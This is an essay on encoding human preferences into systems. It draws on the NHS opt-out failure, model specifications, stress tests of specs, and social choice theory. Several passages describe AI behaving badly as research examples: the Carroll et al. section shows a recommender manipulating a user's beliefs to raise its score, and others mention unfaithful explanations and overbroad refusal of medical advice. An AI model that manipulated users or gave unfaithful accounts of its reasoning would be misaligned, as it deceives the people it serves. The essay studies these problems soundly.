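# Building human preferences into large distributed systems: what gets lost and what practice can do

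## What it means to build human preferences into a large system

Building human preferences into a large system means arranging its people, rules and machines so that what they do together matches what the people concerned want. The preference may come from a patient who wants a medical record kept private, from a city's voters, or from a company that decides how its AI model should behave. Somebody states the preference, and other people and machines have to act on it elsewhere, sometimes years later. Philosophers of technology, voting theorists, scholars of public administration and computer engineers have all worked on parts of this problem, mostly separately.

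A failure in England's National Health Service (NHS) that came to light in summer 2018 illustrates many of the difficulties in a simple form.

### The lost objections

From 2014 patients in England could register a "type 2 opt-out", an instruction to NHS Digital not to share their confidential information for any purpose beyond their own care. NHS Digital was the body that then collected and distributed data from across the health service. A patient told a general practitioner (GP), and the practice added a code to the patient's record. If the practice kept its records in SystmOne, a program made by TPP, the program had to send the code to NHS Digital. When NHS Digital prepared data for researchers, auditors and other recipients, it had to exclude everyone who had opted out.

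On 2 July 2018 the health minister Doyle-Price (2018) told Parliament that TPP's software, SystmOne, had failed to send NHS Digital 150,000 objections that patients had set between March 2015 and June 2018. NHS Digital had therefore not applied them to the data it released from April 2016 to 26 June 2018. The missing objections made up about a tenth of all opt-outs, according to The Register's *'Coding' cockup blamed for NHS cough-up of confidential info against patients' wishes* (2018), and TPP spotted the error. NHS Digital attributed the loss to a coding error in SystmOne and said it could not honour objections it did not know about. It promised to contact the patients and to work with the organisations that had received their data to destroy it "where possible".

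The damage began only in April 2016, a year after the first objections were lost, because until then NHS Digital had not applied anyone's objections. The trade news site Digital Health dates that earlier failure from January 2014 to 29 April 2016. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, recorded in *Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC)* (2016), a notice that bears NHS Digital's former name, that patients had been offered an opt-out which the body then did not implement. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that the objections were not applied because doing so might have kept patients from getting invitations to important health screening. It put the number of objections at almost double the 700,000 first feared. The health service therefore lost the same preference twice, first when officials shelved an instruction that, as designed, reached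 further than most patients can have meant, and again when a workable instruction did not arrive.

A replacement was already running when the error surfaced. Since 25 May 2018 patients have been able to set a "national data opt-out" online, by phone or on paper, and their choice goes straight to NHS Digital without passing through a GP's software. Doyle-Price assured Parliament that this would prevent a repeat. The change removed the step at which the 150,000 objections were lost, but it created new problems. The NHS guidance *Information for GP practices* explains that type 2 opt-outs registered by 11 October 2018 converted automatically to the new kind. The old code had no effect after that date, yet NHS Digital's *Prevent type 2 opt-out code use in TPP SystmOne* (2019) warned practices that a leftover template could still add it to a record, with no pop-up to alert the user. A doctor could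 therefore record a patient's objection and the data could still be shared. The campaign group medConfidential, in *150,000 patients' opt-outs not honoured; their confidential information sold for 3 years* (2018), objected that parents of children under 13 now had to post a seven-page form and four identity documents, when previously they only had to tell the doctor.

### The terms, applied to the case

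A *preference* is what a person or group wants a system to do or not do, whether or not they have said it. The 150,000 patients had stated theirs, and others presumably wanted the same but never raised it with a doctor. A *value* is a standard people use to judge outcomes and can use to justify preferences. One patient might have opted out for privacy and another because they believed companies should not profit from NHS records, and both would have ended up with the same code. The code records the preference but not the value behind it, which matters when a case comes up that the code does not fit.

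A *specification* is the written statement of a preference or value that builders must implement. Here the specification included the code, the rule that practice software should forward it, and the rule that NHS Digital should leave the patient out of released data.

A *socio-technical system* consists of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce an outcome. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) uses the example of an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Whether the result is fair depends partly on the algorithm and partly on whether officials may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. The opt-out likewise depended on doctors' coding habits and a supply contract as well as software.

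Part of that larger whole was a *distributed system*, a set of computers that cooperate by sending messages and have no instantly shared view of the current state. The patient's record at a SystmOne practice contained an objection that was missing from NHS Digital's records. Neither database was faulty on its own, and NHS Digital could not tell from its own records whether a patient had never objected or the objection had never arrived. The default made this worse because having no recorded objection counted as permission. If data had moved only after a positive message of consent, the same coding error would have held data back, and researchers missing a large group of patients would have had a reason to ask why.

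The *operator* is the organisation that runs a system and answers for its behaviour. In the data release, this was NHS Digital, which managed the contract for GP systems on the health department's behalf and sent the data out. It was the operator even though the minister spoke of a "supplier defect" and TPP apologised for its role.

### One person, a group, a developer

The type 2 opt-out is about the easiest preference for a system to honour. One person gives an instruction about their own records, the instruction is close to yes or no, and the person can say whether the system got it right. When such an instruction fails, the problem is usually in delivery, because it gets lost, arrives late, or reaches only some copies of the data.

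A group's choice can go wrong before any machine is involved, because there is no definite group preference to act on until somebody decides how to combine the members' wishes. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) give the example of a factory that pollutes a region and also brings it jobs. One resident defends the factory as good for the community and another condemns it as bad for the community, so both appeal to the same value. More data about the residents will not remove the disagreement. Tzeng and Dignum argue that how to reconcile such views is a normative question and a problem of social choice, which optimisation alone will not answer.

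Individual instructions can also turn into collective questions. OpenSAFELY, a service through which researchers analyse GP records, at one point removed every patient no longer registered with a practice from its TPP data. It wanted to be certain of respecting all "type 1" opt-outs, which keep identifiable information from leaving the GP's record, but the removal made the data less representative of the population. In October 2024 OpenSAFELY (2024) announced that its steering group supported putting those patients back. NHS England chaired the group, which included doctors' bodies, medConfidential and patient representation. The group had to weigh some patients' objections against the usefulness of everyone's data, and people could reject its answer even if they thought every opt-out had been passed on correctly.

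A developer's specification for an AI model differs in that it sets out how the model should behave towards a very large number of people, most of whom never gave the company an instruction. The company then trains the model in the hope that it will behave as described, but the document may leave cases out, and the training may produce something else. Koenig and Rone (2026), in *From tech wars to tech culture wars*, survey conflicts over the social values in generative AI systems and note that such values often enter unintentionally, at various stages of a system's life. The developer also decides what the specification says. A patient whose opt-out goes missing can complain that the NHS did not do what the patient asked, but a user who dislikes a model's conduct may find that it behaved exactly as its developer intended, and that their disagreement is with the developer.

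### Where the idea of embedding values comes from

Talk of building values into technology goes back to *value-sensitive design*, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in the study of human–computer interaction. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel dates it to the 1980s, others to the 1990s. Its premise is that technology is not neutral, because a device's consequences depend on its design as well as its use. Designers should therefore consider moral values from the start and throughout the design process. They should also consider everyone the product affects, including people who never use it.

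Values are too abstract to build from directly. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) addresses this with a "values hierarchy" of three levels. Values are at the top. Norms, in the middle, specify what respecting a value means in a given context. Design requirements, at the bottom, are concrete enough for an engineer to work to. Designers can read the hierarchy downwards to derive requirements, or upwards to ask what each requirement is for.

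Designers who sincerely aim for the same value can build different systems, depending on what they take the value to mean. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as it can, store it anonymously where possible and delete it after a time. If privacy means control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. If privacy means that information flows only where it is appropriate to the context, for example to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers must set the rules for those flows beforehand and build them in.

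The NHS opt-out fits the scheme well. The value is privacy, understood as control. The norm is in the NHS Constitution, which NHS Digital cites in explaining the national opt-out. Patients may request that their confidential information not be used beyond their own care, and may have their objections "considered", which is weaker than having them obeyed. The requirements are to record the choice, transmit it, and remove the patient's record before release. The type 2 opt-out failed even though it looks sound at every level of this hierarchy. A values hierarchy relates statements to one another, so it can show that a requirement serves a value, but not whether a message from one company's computers has reached another's.

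Van de Poel acknowledges that the field has concentrated on the early phases, such as finding out which values matter and resolving conflicts between them, and has paid less attention to realising values in practice. He knows of few good examples in which designers applied the approach from start to finish and someone then systematically evaluated the result. He also thinks there are currently no good methods for validating that a design embeds the values its designers intended.

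### The case against embedding

Verdicchio and Johnson, writing in *AI & Society* in 2023, reject the idea that anyone can add values to AI or embed them in it. They distinguish between AI as a computational artifact, meaning the algorithms, programs and machines, and AI as a socio-technical system, which includes the people around the program. They argue that a value cannot be "in" a program because values are social notions and code is not. Values do belong with AI in the second sense, since both are social, but in their view "embedding" still misdescribes the relation because it treats values as fixed items when people keep reinterpreting them.

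Their best example is an experiment by the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker on a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The social network showed it to fewer women than men. Advertisers of consumer goods value young women as an audience and bid up the price of reaching them, so an algorithm that keeps costs down shows the job advertisement to more men, even though it contains no preference for them. The bias came from the auction, the advertisers' budgets and the code together, and a reviewer who read only the code would have missed it.

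A second example is less convincing. Suppose that Israel's Iron Dome missile defence embodies the value of protecting Israeli lives, and that attackers then find a tactic that gets past it. This raises the question of whether the system has lost that value, even though nobody has changed the code. Defenders of embedding distinguish the values that designers intend, the values that a system embodies, and the values that its operation realises on a given day. On their account, a system embodies a value if its designers built it for that value and proper use in normal circumstances promotes it, so one defeat does not settle the question. But this answer depends heavily on what counts as "proper" and "normal", which somebody has to decide.

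The two sides agree more than their vocabulary suggests. Van de Poel concedes that design does not fully determine which values people realise through a technology, and he asks for monitoring after launch. He and Kudina also criticise talk of fair algorithms that ignores the surrounding system. The two sides differ on what an assessor should do.

On the embedding view, an assessor asks whether the designers built the system for a given value and whether using it as intended brings that value about. The assessor can start with a prototype before launch, and the answers help locate the fault. Patients and doctors used the type 2 opt-out as intended and it still did not protect the patients, so the fault lay in how the system was built. On Verdicchio and Johnson's view, examining the artifact is never enough. The assessor has to look at its effects, ask the people affected, and expect them to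 disagree. They disagreed in 2018, when Doyle-Price described the unauthorised uses as audit and research that improve outcomes for patients, and medConfidential described the same releases as the sale of confidential data to buyers that included private companies.

The philosophical dispute changes little for a plain instruction, because anyone with access to the released data and the GP's record could check whether a patient's record had been included. The warning against embedding matters more for a value like fairness, where people disagree about what would count as success. In both cases, examining one component gives poor evidence about the whole system. Tzeng and Dignum distinguish verification, which is checking that the implementation correctly incorporates the values, from validation, which is checking that the resulting decisions accord with them. NHS Digital's procedure for removing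 objectors could have passed verification on every objection it received, throughout the two years in which the wrong data was going out. Digital Health's *Minister says opt-out data requests for 150,000 patients missed* (2018) reported that, after the discovery, NHS Digital said it was "not aware of any other objections" it had failed to honour, but it could truthfully have said that it knew of none a week before the discovery too. Phil Booth of medConfidential told The Register that patients would have noticed at once if they could have seen how others used their data.

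### The order of the tasks

Honouring a preference takes a series of tasks, and the preference can get lost at any of them. Someone has to write it down, in words or codes that will not cover every case. If it belongs to many people, someone has to combine wishes that conflict. Builders then choose a quantity to measure or optimise in its place, and managers divide the work among teams and suppliers who each see only a part. Engineers must apply the preference to every copy of the data, including copies made before the person expressed it. Companies must pass it to other companies, and AI agents that share a job must keep it intact when they hand over work. Then someone has to check the outcome, ideally by entering a known preference and seeing what comes out, and repair what has gone wrong. Some losses will remain, so operators have to decide what they can honestly promise. The type 2 opt-out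 had problems with two of these tasks: in 2014 it was written with a scope that included screening invitations, and from 2015 there was trouble passing it between companies.

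## Writing a preference down

A written preference has to work in situations that neither its writer nor the person who holds it considered. A patient might express the NHS opt-out as "do not use my record beyond my own care". It is unclear how that applies to an emergency, a dataset without names, or a clinical audit, which checks whether a service's treatment meets the expected standard.

### One sentence and three cases

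The emergency case is easy to decide. If the patient arrives unconscious at a hospital far from home and a doctor opens the record, the doctor is using it for the patient's own care. NHS Digital's *Understanding the national data opt-out* likewise says that the opt-out does not apply when staff use or share information to care for an individual patient.

Anonymised data is a harder case. Taken literally, the sentence rules out any figure a researcher derives from the record, even an anonymous one. But according to NHS Digital, the opt-out covers only information that could identify the patient and concerns their health, care or treatment, so data anonymised in line with the ICO's code of practice falls outside it. That may satisfy a patient who objected for the sake of privacy, but one who objected because companies should not profit from NHS records does not get what they wanted, even though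 everyone has followed the policy.

The audit is the most difficult of the three, because it may improve this patient's later care but is not itself care. Under the UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines upholding objections under the national data opt-out*, the agency applies the opt-out when it releases confidential data for audit, unless the patient has consented to that use or a minister has granted an exemption. The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership, which commissions national audits, says in *National data opt-out* that care organisations must also apply the opt-out when data leaves their control, if the legal basis for the transfer is section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which allows some uses of confidential information without consent. An audit that a hospital runs on its own records would therefore not trigger it. NHS Digital also lists exempt national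 programmes in *Programmes to which the national data opt-out should not be applied*, including the children's epilepsy audit Epilepsy12 and a study that monitors self-harm in Derby. Whether an audit may use the record thus depends on where the data goes, which law permits the transfer and what a minister has decided, which no patient could work out from the original sentence.

Officials have tried to close such gaps with more text. NHS Digital's *National data opt-out operational policy guidance document* sets out the policy's rules at length, with exceptions for court orders and for legal duties, such as handing over documents that a health inspector has the power to demand. It also covers "risk stratification", in which analysts search records for patients who are likely to become seriously ill. This could count as care or as planning, so NHS Digital uses the legal basis to decide, and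 assumes that a transfer that needs section 251 support is not for individual care. Yet the document leaves the detailed interpretation of its two central terms, "individual care" and "anonymised", to other guidance.

### Gaps in contracts and what fills them

Economists and lawyers know this problem as the *incomplete contract*, an agreement that does not specify what the parties must do in every circumstance. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and negotiating over remote possibilities is not worth the effort. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the idea to AI. A developer who writes a reward function, the numerical score a system is trained to increase, is much like an employer drafting a contract. The score reflects the outcomes the developer thought of, and it gives the system no incentive to respect the developer's preferences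 about any others.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. A plumber who agrees to replace a tap knows not to flood the flat below, even if the contract doesn't say so. Custom supplies the missing term, and a court will if the plumber disputes it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research on AI that can connect a bare agreement to the institutions around it, as people do, rather than recommending ever longer contracts.

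Language models have made part of that proposal more realistic than it was in 2018, because they learn from enormous amounts of text about law and manners and can often guess the implied term. But they still have no equivalent of a court. When a judge fills a gap, the ruling guides the next case, and a party who guessed wrong bears the loss. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts law, which has precedents and procedures for interpretation, with the plain-text principles that AI developers write. A model told to "be helpful" has to decide whether helping a student with a take-home exam means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts, and its decision in one conversation does not bind it in the next.

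### Rules, standards, examples and judgement

A writer who knows that gaps will appear can choose wording that makes them easier to handle. A *rule* names the facts that settle a case, for example "before any section 251 release, remove every patient whose record carries this code". A computer can apply it, two clerks will apply it the same way, and an outsider can check the result. But a rule can go wrong in cases its writer didn't foresee. The type 2 opt-out was a rule, and as written it could have stopped screening invitations.

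A general *standard*, such as "use records only as patients would reasonably expect", extends to cases that nobody foresaw, including the screening invitation. But someone has to decide what is reasonable each time the standard is applied. Two officials may decide differently, and the patient cannot know beforehand what the standard permits. Standards can also hide a conflict by naming both sides. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that "be helpful and harmless" merely states the conflict between the two aims, and that a model still has to choose each time they collide.

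*Worked examples* give the intended answer in particular cases and leave the reader to reason by analogy. They can convey a distinction that is hard to define, but they rarely settle which features of the example mattered. In one example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, and describes this as inconsistent with the tobacco example. It may not be, because the essay would have to contain false claims, while a business plan for a legal product need not. The example supports either reading, depending on whether the reader takes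 its lesson to be about harm or about truth.

*Delegated judgement* leaves the decision to a person or body who will see the facts when the case arises, as the opt-out policy leaves exemptions to a minister with an advisory group. This works best for unforeseen cases, but it is slow, it depends on who decides, and the patient has to trust a stranger. An AI model can also leave the judgement to its user. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models 100 requests involving conflicts of values. Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question on 60 of them and Llama 3.3 70B on 42, while no other model did so on more than five. Asking a question takes little time in a chat, but a program that filters millions of records cannot question every patient. Edelman and colleagues add that asking only postpones the problem if the model has no criterion for an adequate answer.

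### A stress test of written specifications

Model specifications mix all these forms and run to many pages, so they are a good test of how much careful drafting leaves undecided. To look for these gaps systematically, Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had exhibited in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They prompted three models to write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, along with slanted versions of each request in which the user already leans towards one value. In one example, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. After discarding refusals and unfinished attempts, the team had more than 410,000 scenarios, of which about 300,000 were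 distinct enough to analyse.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and then matched each answer to a point on the scale. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the models' points on whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. The team set its threshold at 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart, for instance one strongly in favour and one neutral. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models did in more than 70,000.

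Models from different companies may behave differently because the companies want different things. To separate that cause from faults in the specification, Zhang and colleagues tested the five OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini), which OpenAI trains to follow the same specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole specification alongside each answer and marked the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The team used the majority verdict and counted ambiguous verdicts as failures. They took 1,000 scenarios from each of three pools.

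| Pool of scenarios | All five OpenAI models passed | At least one failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all forced conflicts | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The fall from 76.1% to 17.9% is partly arithmetical, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one even under a perfectly clear specification. The last column is better evidence. If the specification allows some answer, five varied attempts should find it more often than five similar ones, yet all five models failed nearly five times as often where they disagreed. When the team sorted the OpenAI scenarios by degree of disagreement, the rate of unanimous failure rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest. Shared training,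 as well as the document, could still cause shared failures, so the team also read individual cases. In some, the principle "assume best intentions" conflicted with the safety restrictions, and a model broke one or the other whether it answered or refused. In others, every answer passed although the answers differed greatly in usefulness. Asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the models declined to explain home-made firearms, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

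The judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Fleiss's kappa was 0.42, which indicates moderate agreement (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but would still prepare the children for college, and the answer supplied one. o3 passed the answer because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two established theories was itself inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to different readings of the text rather than to oversight. That supports their claim that the specification is ambiguous, but it also makes every rate in the table less certain, since the rates depend on the same judges.

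The team built every scenario to force a conflict, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. Even the "random" scenarios were sampled only from conflicts, and the team did not measure how often such conflicts come up in everyday requests.

Newer models also differ widely in how they treat written norms. *TenetBench* (2026) gave fourteen systems realistic requests, in Russian, that conflicted with a clause in a professional code of ethics. Of 3,906 answers, 67.1% conflicted with the clause, and most of those included neither a refusal nor a warning. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided the conflict on 84.9% of the tasks, while the lowest-ranked system did so on 11.8%. Because these codes are not the developers' own specifications, the results mainly show which outside norms a model respects and show less about how clear its own instructions are.

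Ranking the values in a document may not be enough to settle conflicts between them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this approach on 24 models, using 16 values derived from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles. They inferred each model's ranking from its choices between pairs of abstract values, then included that ranking in the model's instructions when it chose between actions in concrete dilemmas. The choices did not reliably move closer to the ranking, and Claude models moved further from it. They cite an earlier experiment in which a similar prompt improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A developer's ranking, built in through training, might work better than a prompt. But when the models could answer "depends" or "equal" in the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of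 the time, so a complete ranking may impose an order that did not exist.

### Preferences without their reasons

For people too, "it depends" is often the honest answer, and what it depends on is their reasons. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept, because it records that a person puts one option above another and nothing about why. Many methods for learning what people want use only this thin record. They assume that the probability of a choice *c* follows

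P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, a single number for how good its outcome is likely to be. The parameter β sets how consistently the person picks the better option, from pure chance at zero to never making a mistake as β grows without limit. Everything the person cares about has to fit into U.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system that learns only how a person ranks options is unlikely to rank new ones in ways the person would endorse. For example, patients who opt out may disagree about anonymised data, but no number of identical opt-outs would reveal that. A single number also forces comparisons that people may decline to make. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom may prefer neither, without regarding them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would model such a decision in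 stages, in which the person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. They also think an AI system should meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

Edelman and colleagues take the criticism further, arguing that a person who puts career before relationships leaves the same record whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. They think writing values out in plain text does not solve this, because the text has no structure that separates a value from a slogan or shows how one principle relates to another. If a developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the model may begin refusing to give any medical advice. They propose "thick models of value", which would store values together with their justifications. In one method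 they describe, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what the chatbot should pay attention to, and people who would answer "pro-life" and "pro-choice" in a simple poll may name considerations they share. Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

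In practice, though, reasons are much harder to check than instructions. An auditor can compare a released file with the list of objectors and find every breach, but has no comparable test for whether the release respected the patients' reasons, and an operator who wants the data can always argue that it did. What people say they want also depends on how they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people favour a medical treatment more when it is described by its survival rate than by its death rate, and express different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the options. An interview about reasons would be open to the same effects.

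When an instruction concerns a person's own record, this is a good argument for treating it as binding and consulting the person's reason only in cases the instruction doesn't settle, such as the anonymised dataset. In that case, a space on the form for the patient to explain the objection might have helped more than any rewording of "record".

### When people change, and when systems change them

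Even a full statement of what someone wants, and why, describes them only at the time it was written. Kanwal and Tran distinguish passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, and cite evidence that all four change with age, circumstances and a person's past choices. A patient who opts out at thirty may fall ill at sixty and wish that more records had been available to researchers.

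Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of a person a system should serve when that person's preferences change. In their example, Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some. The assistant must either override what she wants now or defeat the purpose of her first instruction. It can also influence what she comes to want. If its developer trained it to maximise her eventual satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, but in a way her earlier self would have found horrifying.

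A second example puts numbers on the incentive. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and a recommender system can either show him some or do nothing. The first time it shows them, Bob rates the experience at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later helping at +100. Write θₜ for Bob's state of mind at step *t*, and R(aₜ; θₜ) for his rating, in that state, of the system's action aₜ. A system that learns from people's reactions as they occur, as recommenders trained on clicks roughly do, maximises the expected value of

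Σₜ R(aₜ; θₜ).

Over three or more steps, the system scores higher by changing Bob's tastes than by leaving them alone, because his changed tastes count towards its score. This requires no intention to manipulate him.

Freezing the specification replaces θₜ with θ₀, Bob's state of mind when the developer recorded his preferences:

Σₜ R(aₜ; θ₀).

This protects a Bob who starts out sceptical. If he was already a believer when his preference was recorded, the best policy is to keep feeding him theories and win him back if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in and point out that regular retraining may not undo it, since a Bob who still believes will ask for more theories. Freezing the preference also doesn't always remove the incentive to change people. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he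 had it. A system that optimised for his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including the person's final judgement, the judgement they would have reached without the system, and a horizon so short that the system ignores the future. Each either rewards influence that the person may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. Their own most careful proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition. These are small constructed examples with chosen numbers, so they show what an objective rewards, but not how much any existing recommender or chatbot has changed its users.

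### Whether a specification should stay open

Spizzirri attributes much of this to specifications "closing", meaning that they stop updating from the process they govern. The argument combines three older problems. Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, human values conflict with no common scale to measure them on, and a powerful system changes the world for which its values were written. To illustrate the third problem, suppose developers train a model to be transparent, by which they mean that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The model later becomes able to give clear explanations that do not match how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean that explanations are clear or that they are accurate, and the specification does not settle which, because nobody needed the distinction when they wrote it.

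On this view, regular revision helps but is not enough, because it replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Spizzirri calls a system closed if its objective stays fixed while it operates and it cannot revise the concepts it uses to interpret that objective, even if its internal parameters keep changing. An open system would continuously revise both the objective and the concepts through its interactions with people and the consequences of its actions.

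The diagnosis fits some of the evidence. The meaning of "transparent" does shift, and Carroll and colleagues' lock-in is a case where scheduled updates fail. But closure did not cause the contradictions that Zhang and colleagues found, because a clash between assuming good intentions and withholding dangerous information exists from the day a specification is published. Spizzirri also cites findings that models misbehave more when they act with tools than standard tests would predict. These findings show that behaviour changes with circumstances, but they do not compare a closed specification with an open one, and *The Specification Trap* contains no experiment that does.

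Openness has its own serious problem, as Bob's case shows. A system that continuously updates its values from the people it deals with will absorb the changes it has caused in them. Spizzirri accepts that an open process could be manipulated or drift, and that checking it would be at least as hard as checking a fixed text. The defence is that people can watch such a process and intervene, as adults do with a child's moral development, though Spizzirri leaves open whether the monitoring rules would themselves have to be fixed. The proposal is meant for highly autonomous systems, and Spizzirri considers a closed specification often adequate for bounded tools under outside supervision. The software that removes objectors from NHS data is certainly such a tool, and patients would gain nothing if it developed its own understanding of consent.

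The comparison with contracts suggests that it is more useful to ask who may reopen a specification than whether it is open. A court that fills a gap in a contract is not a party to it, but an AI system that revised the concepts in its own specification would be interpreting its own obligations, and the people it serves would have no stable text to hold it to. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, in which developers use scenarios where models or judges disagree to find passages that need clearer definitions or more examples. They did not test whether rewriting those passages reduces the disagreement. But under this approach the text stays fixed between revisions, so outsiders can test a model against it, and people still decide whether to change it.

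## Combining the preferences of many people

A patient who opts out of data sharing makes a choice about one record. But if a developer decides whether a chatbot should sound like a person and gives every user the same model, some users will get the opposite of what they asked for. A system with one shared behaviour has to combine conflicting preferences, and different methods can produce different winners from the same answers. A majority vote ignores how strongly each person feels. Adding up everyone's satisfaction accounts for this, but it lets a few people with intense wishes outweigh many with mild ones.

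A choice that looks technical can decide whose wishes count. The slides *Whose Preferences?*, from the Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, describe an assistant that learns to help with peer review from all the reviews a conference has received. Reviewers who wrote more reviews have more influence over it, and they tend to be senior researchers at top institutions. Giving each reviewer equal weight would correct that but make the estimates noisier. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom and what is sacrificed, and treats this as a question of governance.

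### What people ask of AI

How much people disagree about AI can partly be measured. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Each respondent wrote two to five sentences as if instructing an AI model how to behave. One researcher coded every answer against a list of values, marking each value as requested, rejected or mixed. A second independently coded a tenth of the answers and agreed with the first only moderately (Cohen's kappa = 0.49), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

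Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them judge, and others wanted sourced facts that experts agree on. A few wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. An answer that reports the expert consensus on a contested subject would satisfy the second group but might seem evasive to the third.

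Other requests conflicted. About 15% of respondents mentioned whether the model should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Guardrails, the restrictions on what a model will say or do, came up in 11% of answers. Of those answers, 65% were in favour and 23% were against, and some opponents called guardrails censorship. Many people also attached conditions, such as that the model should not use abusive language "unless expressly requested". A rater who can only pick the better of two responses cannot express such a condition.

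These were first thoughts, about 40 words long on average, and someone who didn't mention guardrails may still have firm views on them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also infer from the persistence of factual errors in AI models that current training fails to identify what people want. That inference is weaker, since a developer may know that users want accuracy but not know how to achieve it. A smaller finding supports them better. In two of the 50 PRISM conversations they checked, the user had chosen the response with the most mistakes. People who want accurate answers will still choose a response with errors if they don't notice them.

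### Arrow's theorem

Even when everyone's preferences are clear and sincere, combining them can fail, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C; a second ranks them B, C, A; and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would therefore prefer another.

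In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking might be expected to meet:

- It gives a result whatever rankings people happen to hold.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
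- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's whatever the others want.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

With three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. Several ways around the theorem exist, but each gives up a condition or needs information that rankings don't contain.

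Relaxing the second condition, so that indifference need not carry over from one pair of options to the next, helps very little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that each member of some group of people would then hold a veto.

Relaxing the first is more promising, because people's rankings often follow a pattern. If the options lie along a line, such as guardrails from strict to lax, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, then their preferences are *single-peaked*. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such people always gives a proper ranking, with the median person's favourite at the top. Relying on this result requires a good reason to expect the pattern. Someone who likes moderate guardrails less than either strict guardrails or none does not fit it.

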